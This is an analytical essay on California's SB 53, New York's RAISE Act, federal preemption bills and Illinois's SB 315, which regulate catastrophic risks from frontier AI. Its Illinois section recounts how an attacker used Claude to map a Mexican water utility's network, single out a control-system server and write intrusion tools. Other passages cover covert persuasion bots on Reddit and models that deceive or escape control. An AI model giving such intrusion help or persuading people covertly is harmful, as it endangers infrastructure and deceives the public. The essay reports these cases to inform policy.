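The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. Courts have long held that a law violates this rule, and is "void for vagueness", if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it as they please.

Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal laws or laws that threaten free speech. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court upheld a village's licensing rule for shops that sold drug paraphernalia. It reasoned that businesses can read the rules in advance and ask officials what they mean. It also noted that a law is less likely to be unfairly vague if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing.

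A law can survive a vagueness challenge even if some borderline cases are hard to decide. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that made judges imagine the ordinary version of a crime and decide whether it posed a serious potential risk of injury. But the Court did not doubt that laws may generally apply a substantial-risk standard to a person's actual conduct.

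By these standards, SB 53 would probably survive a challenge to the whole law. Its penalties are civil, only the Attorney General can seek them, and they fall on companies that can afford good lawyers. The law excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Most of the duties that carry penalties are also fairly concrete. A large developer can tell whether it has published a framework, and the commitments it must follow are ones it wrote itself.

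The reporting duty is more open to legal challenge. A large developer that discovers a deceptive model has 15 days to decide whether the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If it wrongly decides not to report, it faces a penalty even if it acted in good faith, because the good-faith excuse covers only statements. A company might reasonably say that it had to guess. It could also argue that courts should apply the stricter test for laws about speech, because the law compels it to publish its views on risk. But if a court struck down one reporting clause, the rest of SB 53 could stand, because the legislature made its provisions severable.

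Chamber of Progress combined the complaint that the catastrophes were hypothetical with the complaint that the wording was vague, but the two need different answers. A hypothetical event can be defined precisely, such as the failure of a dam that nobody has built yet, and a rule can be vague about something that happens every day, such as driving at a reasonable speed. The late amendments met several of the opponents' objections about breadth, but no rewording could have made the catastrophes less hypothetical.

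### The harms the law leaves out

SB 53 also drew criticism for being too narrow. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told San Francisco Public Press that the whistleblower protections now covered "only certain people" and certain kinds of catastrophic threat. The narrow definition also affects the rest of the law, and it excludes several harms that legislators had good reason to worry about.

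In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described three risks of frontier models that do not appear in the definition:

- **Mass persuasion.** Staff cited research in which chatbots out-persuaded humans, particularly when they had personal information. They also described a secret experiment in which researchers placed bots on Reddit to change people's minds. One of the bots claimed to be a Black man and criticised the Black Lives Matter movement.
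- **Discrimination.** Staff listed bias among the harms that AI had already caused.
- **Job loss.** Staff included workforce displacement in the same list.

The law therefore covers some harms that had not yet happened but leaves out others that had. Leaving out discrimination and job loss is defensible. Job applicants can complain under civil-rights law if an algorithm unfairly rejects them, and states can regulate hiring software directly. Job loss calls for policies such as unemployment insurance and retraining, and it may not involve an incident to report. Both problems usually develop slowly enough for legislators to respond.

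Persuasion is a more serious omission. A few developers could influence a great many people through their chatbots, and a legislature cannot rerun an election it later finds was manipulated. But persuasion is usually legal, and it is hard to say how many changed minds would be equivalent to 50 deaths. Including it would have invited stronger objections about vagueness and free speech.

The law also leaves out ordinary malfunctions. If a hospital chain used a frontier model to calculate drug doses and an error killed 200 patients, the deaths would not meet the definition, because the model had not helped with a weapon, committed murder or evaded anyone's control. SB 1047 might have covered this case under its catch-all clause for grave harms of comparable severity. SB 53 has no such clause, which makes its list clearer but excludes some disasters that kill far more than 50 people.

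An AI agent that tricked 3 million people into sending it $400 each would steal $1.2 billion. The July draft would probably have counted this as one scheme, but a developer could now describe it as 3 million incidents. Fraud on that scale usually consists of many small thefts, so removing "scheme" weakened the law's coverage of theft in particular.

CalChamber's best argument for a short list was that a developer's safety plan works better when it focuses on certain risks. A framework that covers everything from nuclear weapons to biased job adverts could easily become a long document that nobody uses.

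Adding more harms might also achieve less than critics hope. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 sets no minimum standard, so a company could write that it does essentially nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant. If the law listed persuasion, a company could say the same about it.

### Dangerous small models

Besides specialised models, the law excludes some general-purpose models because they were trained with too little computation. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations does not count as a frontier model, even if it gives better advice on biological weapons than one trained with twice as many.

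CalChamber argued that SB 53 was both too broad and too narrow. It pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a highly capable model with relatively few resources. Committee staff listed DeepSeek's R1 among modern frontier models, but R1 does not appear in the CSIS count of models above 10^26 operations.

The California working group had similar doubts and recommended that legislators use training compute, if at all, as an initial filter to find developers that deserved closer attention. It also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, which could miss small companies with influential models and catch large companies from other industries that were only trying out AI. The legislature nevertheless added a revenue threshold of $100 million in July and raised it to $500 million by September.

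Legislators had some evidence that size would become a worse guide over time. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that developers may need less compute to build a model capable of catastrophic harm as training becomes more efficient. The July 8 draft had included a finding that 10^26 operations "captures the current frontier", but the committee removed it.

Opponents wanted a test based on what a model can do. Such a test would match the danger better, but developers could not apply it before training. Legislators would also have to specify which abilities mattered, how to test for them and what score was too high. Companies could then make the same complaints about vagueness that CalChamber and Chamber of Progress made about catastrophic risk.

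A two-stage test would have been a reasonable compromise. Models above a low compute threshold would have undergone basic testing, and those with dangerous abilities would have faced the full duties. This would have followed the working group's idea of a filter more closely than SB 53 does. But it would have required smaller companies to run tests, and the legislature wanted to avoid burdening them.

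The July draft would have let the Attorney General revise the definition of a large developer by regulation, but not extend it to smaller companies. CalChamber objected to giving an official so much power. The enacted law leaves any changes to the legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks California can probably keep the definition current this way, since its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year.

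In its yearly review, the department must consider whether a company can tell before training if the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. All three considerations favour a test that counts the computing operations used in training over one that measures how dangerous a model is.

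## New York's law and the argument for waiting for Congress

New York's legislature passed a catastrophic-harm bill on June 12, 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores of Manhattan and Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn, both Democrats, sponsored it. The June text of their Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was closer to the bill Newsom had vetoed than to the one he later signed, because it banned companies from releasing models that were too dangerous. Governor Hochul negotiated the ban out of the bill, and New York adopted most of California's law plus a few stricter rules of its own.

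### The sponsors' case

When the bill passed, Gounardes gave his reasons in a statement on the New York State Senate website. He cited warnings about biological attacks and about society losing control of general-purpose AI. He added that people had already used American models for surveillance of citizens in China, for scams run from Cambodia and in a "global cybercrime network". He also quoted OpenAI's warning that its latest model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices with biological threats. Committee staff in California used the same passage a month later.

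The bill did little about the surveillance and the scams, though both were real. Its list of critical harms left out surveillance. A scam counted only if a model committed the crime with no meaningful human intervention and the losses reached $1 billion, whereas people run the scams in Cambodia. OpenAI's warning was better evidence for this law because it concerned a weapon that might kill hundreds.

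Bores put more weight on broken promises. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the bill mostly repeated what large technology companies had promised the Biden White House and the Seoul summit. He said their behaviour "didn't add up to those commitments" and that the bill held them "to even less than what they promised". He had a point even about the ban, because the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had agreed not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But the commitments let the companies set those thresholds themselves, while under the bill a court could have found a risk unreasonable whatever the company's threshold.

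In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant" and complained that the world was not taking his company's warnings seriously. Within days, the RAISE Act's sponsors wrote in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025) that "Sam Altman is right: the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now." Altman's remarks are decent evidence that OpenAI was worried, but they are not an endorsement of the act, since a worried company may well prefer a different law or a federal one.

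The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition letter to the legislature's leaders, predicted that the bill would place "unworkable burdens" on developers in New York and nationally. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected to how much authority the bill gave the Attorney General and other state officials.

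### The act that passed in June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause the harm or materially enable it, in one of these ways:

- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
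- A model, with no meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.

Harm done by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. These further conditions addressed much of the objection, already raised in California, that developers would be held responsible for strangers' crimes.

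In some ways this definition was broader than the one California adopted that September. It did not require a single incident, so an AI agent that stole $400 from each of 3 million people would have caused a critical harm. It also covered recklessness, so a model that recklessly opened a dam and drowned 120 people would have qualified. But its casualty threshold was higher, which excluded an attack that killed 60 people.

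The act banned large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included a company's own use of the model for anything except development, testing and legal compliance, so a company could not have avoided the ban by using a dangerous model only in-house. A large developer also had to adopt "appropriate safeguards", publish a safety protocol, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

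The act also covered some smaller models. Knowledge distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one, giving it similar abilities at much lower cost. A distilled copy of a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if the computing power used to make it cost more than $5 million. Only companies that had already spent over $100 million training frontier models had to comply, so a newcomer's distilled model would not have been covered. Still, this provision, which SB 53 lacks, partly answered the objection that a compute threshold misses dangerous small models.

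Legislators had already softened the bill before passing it. The version introduced in the New York State Assembly in March 2025 required yearly independent audits and protected whistleblowers. It set penalties of up to 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models for a first violation, and up to 15 percent for later ones. For a company that had spent $1 billion, the first penalty could have been $50 million. The version passed in June dropped the audits and the whistleblower rules and capped the first penalty at $10 million.

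### Hochul's rewrite

The sponsors of the RAISE Act had good reason to negotiate with the governor of New York, who has an unusual advantage in bargaining over bills. MultiState explains that, by long custom, legislators do not send her a bill until she asks for it, and she can leave a controversial one until the end of the year. In June 2023 the legislature passed a bill banning non-compete agreements. She did not request it until December 22, and then vetoed it.

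The delay also gave Hochul a finished law to copy. California's SB 53 was still a draft when New York's legislators voted, but Newsom signed it in September. *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (City & State, 2025) reports that she then proposed replacing the whole bill with California's exact wording, and that legislators bargained some stricter provisions back in. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that she had proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it.

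Hochul signed the original text on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it the following year. In her approval message, she said the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and promised frameworks with "standardized criteria" to remedy this (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*).

Bores introduced the amendments on January 6, 2026. They passed the second chamber on March 11 and Hochul signed them on March 27, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original act was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after she signed it, so on paper New York may have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models for the eight days before she signed the amendments.

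The amendments repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the new text.

| Subject | Passed June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50, in a single incident |
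| Crimes by a model | Any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion, theft or a cyberattack |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Stolen model weights | Reportable if the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if someone dies or is injured |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
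| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General and the homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

#### Whether the new text is more specific

Hochul's complaint was justified for parts of the June text. A company could have owed up to $30 million because a court disagreed with it about which safeguards were "appropriate" or which risks were "unreasonable". Unlike SB 1047, the RAISE Act did not even list factors for judges to consider.

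The amendments dealt with this mostly by deleting the vague duties. A large developer must now describe how it handles ten listed subjects, such as its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its protection of unreleased model weights, and any reader can see whether one is missing. Revenue is also a clearer test than spending on computing power, because a company can take it from its accounts instead of estimating what cloud computing would have cost.

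California's definition of catastrophic risk did less to make the act specific. The test in the June text was whether a model had acted with "no meaningful human intervention", and the new test is whether it acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A company will find it just as hard to classify an attack that a criminal starts and a model finishes. The list of crimes is shorter and clearer, but the main gain is that a developer can assess a model once and use the result in both states.

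#### What New York lost and kept

The ban was the largest loss. Without it, a company would break the law by releasing a model above a certain level of risk only if its own framework promised to withhold such a model. The Attorney General also lost the express power in the June text to seek a court order against a violation. A court order might have mattered more than a fine if a dangerous release was days away.

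The loss of early warnings has received too little attention. The June text required a developer to report a theft of model weights, a serious failure of its controls, or a model acting without a user's request whenever the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, even if nobody was hurt. New York replaced this requirement with California's list of critical safety incidents, which includes theft and loss of control only if they cause death or injury. The 72-hour reporting deadline remains but applies to fewer events.

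The deadline is still much stricter than California's 15 days. It starts once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay its report by investigating until it is certain. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the stricter deadline, wider access to incident reports and the new office as improvements on California's law.

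The office may be the most useful of these. It will be able to make rules, and large developers will fund it, so it won't have to compete with other state programmes for money. From 2028 it must publish a yearly report with recommended changes to the act. It also gives New York somewhere to employ people who can judge what developers disclose. The Reason Foundation's worry about official discretion still applies, though now to officials' new power to write detailed rules about disclosure. They no longer have a say over whether a model is too dangerous to release.

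### Why opponents wanted to leave it to Congress

A pandemic started in Buffalo with a chatbot's advice would spread beyond New York, and developers offer the same models in every state. The federal government also has classified intelligence about weapons, which state officials mostly lack. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These are good reasons to think Congress would write a better law than New York's legislature, but they don't reduce the danger while Congress decides.

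The other argument is that differing state laws could hold back American AI development. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned of "a patchwork that could disrupt innovation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that "fifty different state laws" could make the United States fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

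This is a serious objection to state AI law as a whole, which covers hiring software, deepfakes, privacy and much else, but a weak one to the catastrophic-harm laws, because only three states have them and all three use the same definition of catastrophic risk. A company that can meet New York's three-day deadline for reporting an incident can send a similar report to California well within its 15-day deadline. The remaining differences, such as New York's ownership filings and Illinois's audits, will add costs, but only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The objection would become much stronger if ten more states each added their own requirements.

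Industry's reaction to the rewritten act supports this. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for New York's technology companies, called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" in the absence of federal action. By then Hochul had secured the removal of the ban and a 90 percent cut in the maximum penalties, so the group was accepting a law as mild as the California one it matched. In May 2026, large technology firms were still lobbying for a federal standard to replace state rules.

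### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025, before New York voted on the RAISE Act, a US House committee approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety rules in exchange. Gounardes and more than 50 other New York legislators wrote to the Speaker on May 15 to demand its removal, calling AI "a bipartisan issue and an urgent one", according to the New York State Senate. The US Senate later rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The vote is strong evidence that senators opposed blocking state laws without setting federal rules, but weak evidence of their views on catastrophic harm laws, since no state had enacted one yet.

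President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. In December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also threatened to withhold federal money from states with laws his administration considered onerous. The money is part of a $42.5 billion programme for broadband internet, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

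The order could not repeal any law, because a president's instruction to his own departments is not a statute. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* suggests that the uncertainty might still lead states to adjust their timetables. New York was not visibly deterred, and Colorado's Attorney General threatened to sue over the order.

### The federal bills of 2026

Members of Congress began drafting rules in 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft in March that would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the more important proposal on June 4. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating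 how companies build AI models, but let them regulate how people use the models.

The draft's provisions on catastrophic harm relied heavily on the state laws it would displace. It borrowed their revenue threshold, their "frontier AI framework" and their thresholds for casualties and property damage. Congress would have had fewer existing rules to draw on if California and New York had waited for it to act.

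The draft was tougher than New York's law in some respects. Independent auditors would have checked each large developer every six months, with full access to its records and systems. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could have cost $30 million, ten times New York's maximum for a repeat offence. Preemption therefore need not mean weaker rules. But the audit and transparency requirements would have expired after three years, along with the freeze on state laws, unless Congress renewed them.

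House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, opposed any attempt to restrict the states. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that state lawmakers had been a "backstop for tech accountability" for two decades while Congress stalled.

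The sponsors split the draft into separate bills and put the provisions on catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. It would set national standards for frameworks, audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

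By mid-September, eleven bills from the package had cleared a House committee, but none had reached the floor. The FRONTIER Act was waiting in a different committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a vote on a combined bill in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow". Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who wanted the legislation to pass, said he had not yet seen "a serious AI bill come to the floor". Their comments largely match the states' main reply to the argument for waiting, which is that Congress has not acted.

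Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Bills not passed by then will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on December 1 that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

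Trahan's change matters for the argument about waiting because states lose almost nothing by acting early if Congress sets only a minimum. The federal law would replace their weaker rules and leave the stricter ones in force. New York, for example, could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal one were longer. If Congress instead sets a single national rule, as many companies want, the states' laws may last only a few years. New York would still have had some protection during that time, at a modest cost to a handful of large companies.

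Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, made a better argument against early state action. He said in May 2026 that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because the states' laws differ. He is partly right, since officials who run a programme tend to defend it. But that is as much a reason for Congress to act quickly as for states to wait. The RAISE Act also leaves some room for federal rules. If federal rules on incident reporting are at least as strict as New York's, the state office may let developers follow those and send New York copies of their reports.

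### Challenges in court

In his order, Trump told the Justice Department to rely on free speech and interstate commerce. xAI had already sued Colorado on those grounds, among others, but the two sides paused the case before any ruling. By June 2026 the administration's campaign against state laws had "stalled in the courts", Broadband Breakfast reported. The amended RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so no developer has yet paid a penalty under it.

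Challengers would argue on free-speech grounds that the state cannot force a company to publish its opinions about danger. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, made a related argument in November 2026 against a different New York law, which requires social media platforms to show warnings about addictive features. It claimed that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing users to view the warnings (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*).

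The RAISE Act is in one respect easier to defend than a warning label, because a developer writes its own framework instead of repeating the state's message. But that may not be enough to protect the law in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech. The judges thought the law probably compelled companies to speak on controversial questions. A developer could argue that whether its model might help someone start a pandemic is also a controversial question. New York could answer that a test result is a fact about a product, as in a crash test, and that most large developers already publish such results voluntarily. Confidential incident reports should be even easier to defend, since companies in many industries have to file similar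 reports.

The interstate-commerce claim looks weaker. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. A state may not favour its own businesses over those from other states, but a law does not fail merely because companies elsewhere have to change what they do. The RAISE Act treats a developer in Manhattan the same as one in San Francisco. A challenger would have to show that the burden on trade clearly outweighs the local benefit, which is difficult when the law mainly requires developers to publish a document and report emergencies.

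## Illinois in 2026 and the appeal to harms that had happened

Illinois lawmakers adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word in 2026, but they could cite new events in its defence. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of SB 315, argued at the signing ceremony on July 6 that the harms were not theoretical. According to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), he cited "the first AI-inspired mass shooting" and the use of AI to attack "a municipal water and drainage utility". He also alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had said was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public.

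Didech gave that speech almost six weeks after the House voted, so it is better evidence of how he wanted to defend the law than of what persuaded his colleagues. In committee, Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, told legislators that three leading companies had reported in their own evaluations that their models could provide meaningful help in building a biological weapon (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). In 2025 several developers had said only that they could not rule this out, so Wisor may have overstated their findings.

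The Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, still made the older argument, which does not depend on past harm. The Illinois Senate Democrats quoted her as wanting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

The bill passed both chambers within two weeks of its sponsors announcing it on May 13. The Senate passed it the following week by 52 votes to 5. A House committee approved it 12 to 0 on May 26, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2026), and the full House passed it 110 to 0 the next day. All five senators who voted no were Republicans, but the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, co-sponsored the bill.

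OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Anthropic said the bill turned practices that leading developers already followed voluntarily into a baseline for everyone, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). OpenAI praised "reverse federalism", in which states adopt matching laws until they amount to a national framework. Lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois have about 20 percent of the country's people but 40 percent of its AI market.

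Two of the largest developers supported the bill, which made it hard for the remaining opponents to call the danger imaginary. In California, industry groups had dismissed the catastrophes as hypothetical, but in Illinois they largely accepted the bill's goals, according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues”* (2026), and argued about auditors instead.

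### The mass shooting

Dougherty's report does not say which shooting Didech meant. At least two fit, and in both the suspected attacker had used ChatGPT.

On February 10, 2026, according to Canadian police, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her account the previous June. An automated system had flagged her descriptions of gun violence, and staff debated whether to call the police, according to Mother Jones (2026). Company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk. CP24 (2026) reported that she got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police named her.

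In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI confirmed the ban and the decision not to contact police. It also said it would have told police about the account under the measures it adopted after the shooting. That is a serious admission about its reporting rules, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT inspired the attack. Police were still reviewing electronic devices in February, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). In March, British Columbia's chief coroner ordered an inquest that would examine AI's role, as JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reported. If Didech meant Tumbler Ridge, calling the attack "AI-inspired" presumed a role for AI that the coroner had only begun to investigate.

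The other candidate is the shooting at Florida State University on April 17, 2025, in which two people died and six were injured. A lawsuit by one victim's family alleges that the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition, the media attention mass killers receive and when the student union would be busiest. The Daily Wire's *The Next Radical Shooter May Have An AI Assistant* describes the suit and a criminal investigation by Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier. He has accused OpenAI of having "facilitated" the shooting, according to Futurism's *Facilitated by ChatGPT*. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting and says its answers were publicly available information.

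The Florida shooting came ten months before Tumbler Ridge, so it has the better claim to be first. The alleged help was also more practical, though allegations in a lawsuit are not findings. Other attackers had used chatbots before either shooting. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 after using ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives.

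### The attack on the water utility

Didech's wording closely matches a case in *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials, and Dragos analysed more than 350 items, mostly malicious scripts that the models had written.

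The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the systems for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment. It singled out the server as a valuable target, though the attacker had not been looking for industrial systems. Claude then researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

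Claude did most of the technical work. It wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for tasks such as stealing passwords and moving between machines, and kept revising it as parts failed. The GPT models processed the stolen data and produced reports in Spanish.

The techniques were already public. Dragos concluded that the models mainly cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours and supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker seemed to lack. This is unusually good evidence of marginal risk because it comes from a real attack. But Dragos also cautioned against hype, noting that it had not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously and that it thought current models gave them no new abilities specific to industrial equipment.

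Didech was right that somebody had used AI to attack a water utility, but the attempt to reach the equipment had failed. A listener might wrongly picture contaminated water or dry taps.

### A model kept from the public

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos was a precaution, not a harm that had happened. It is more convincing than the warnings developers published in 2025 because withholding a model costs revenue, but the judgement was still Anthropic's own.

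Of Didech's examples, Mythos fits the law best, because SB 315 is about foreseeable risks and Anthropic had foreseen one. The public knew about Mythos because Anthropic chose to talk about it, but might learn little about such a model from the law itself. As in California, a large developer that keeps a model in-house only has to send its risk summaries to the state, and the text published by the Illinois General Assembly exempts those summaries from the state's Freedom of Information Act.

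### Events below the law's own threshold

Dougherty incorrectly gave the law's threshold for property damage as $1 million. The statute's threshold is more than $1 billion in property damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, in a single incident. The mistake matters because a break-in at one utility could plausibly cost $1 million to clean up.

| Event | Known harm | Above the threshold? | Conduct the act lists? |
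|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | 8 killed, about 25 injured | No | No, because a person committed the murders, using guns |
| Florida State University shooting | 2 killed, 6 injured | No | No, for the same reason |
| Monterrey water utility | Office network compromised, no reported casualties | No sign of losses near $1 billion | Arguable, because a person ran the attack but Claude picked one of the targets |
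| Anthropic withholds Mythos | None | No | Possibly, as a risk of autonomous cyberattacks |

The shootings fall outside the act's definition of a catastrophe more because of how people were killed than because of how many died. Even if a gunman who had planned an attack with ChatGPT killed 500 people, the act would not count it as a catastrophe, because guns are not among its listed weapons and the model would not have done the killing itself. OpenAI's defence in the Florida case, that the information was already public, also matches one of the act's exclusions.

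SB 315 would not have required OpenAI to call the police in June 2025 either, because a user describing violence to a chatbot is not a critical safety incident. A law aimed at cases like Tumbler Ridge would look more like the rules for psychotherapists, whom many states require or allow to warn others when a patient makes a serious threat.

The water-utility attack falls into the gap that California's wording had left between human-directed and autonomous attacks. A person chose the organisation to attack, but Claude chose the control system to target within it. If the passwords had worked and the attack had caused billions in damage, lawyers could have argued over whether the attacker's role amounted to "meaningful human oversight".

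Didech's examples therefore show that people planning violence consult chatbots and that a model can carry out much of a break-in, but not that the harms SB 315 regulates had already happened. They also leave open whether such cases make a catastrophe more likely. Regulating how companies report threats and how water utilities protect their networks would be a better way to prevent a repeat of these events. The break-ins by AI agents that developers disclosed later in 2026 came closer to the autonomous conduct the act lists.

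The water-utility attack could still affect what companies do under the act. If a developer's model has picked out an industrial control system without being told to look for one, the developer can hardly treat an attack on infrastructure as unforeseeable when it assesses its next model.

Didech also promised more than the act delivers. *Welch, House Democrats Deliver Nation-Leading AI Accountability Law*, an announcement by Illinois House Speaker Emanuel “Chris” Welch, quotes Didech as saying that companies would have to prevent serious harm, "especially when it comes to protecting children". Didech's own bill from January had included child-protection plans for chatbots, but the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 315 does not mention children.

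### Cars, electricity and aircraft

At the signing, Didech compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel. He said that in every case the government had built safeguards rather than banning the technology or taking a "hands-off approach". That is roughly what happened in the end, but the comparison leaves out how long the safeguards took, which was the main issue in the debate over AI.

In California, Senator Wiener had already cited cars as an example of acting late. When Congress passed a car safety law in 1966, about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. Aircraft are a better example of early action. In 1926, when few Americans had ever flown as passengers, Congress passed a law introducing federal certificates for planes and pilots.

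Regulators of cars and planes could also learn from accidents. Investigators examined wreckage, engineers changed a part, and officials could see whether fewer people died. Legislators who want to prevent the first AI catastrophe have no such record, so the comparison supports having safeguards but doesn't show which ones would work.

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for AI rules like those for aircraft. Aviation rules are much stricter than SB 315. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve the design of a new airliner before it carries passengers, whereas no Illinois official approves an AI model. Wisor told Dougherty that he would like outsiders to judge when models are ready for release, which would be closer to how aircraft are regulated.

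Aircraft approval works partly because engineers know what to test. They can bend a wing until it breaks and compare that force with the strongest force it will meet in flight. AI developers have no equivalent test for whether a model will help somebody start a pandemic. A government that copied aviation's approval system before such tests existed could approve dangerous models or block harmless ones.

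### Why Illinois added an audit

Under a disclosure law, the public mostly has to trust what a company says about itself. Suppose a developer's framework promises ten tests before each release. A rival is about to launch, so the developer runs seven and states that it followed its framework. That would be illegal in California as well as Illinois, but the Attorney General would probably never find out unless an employee came forward.

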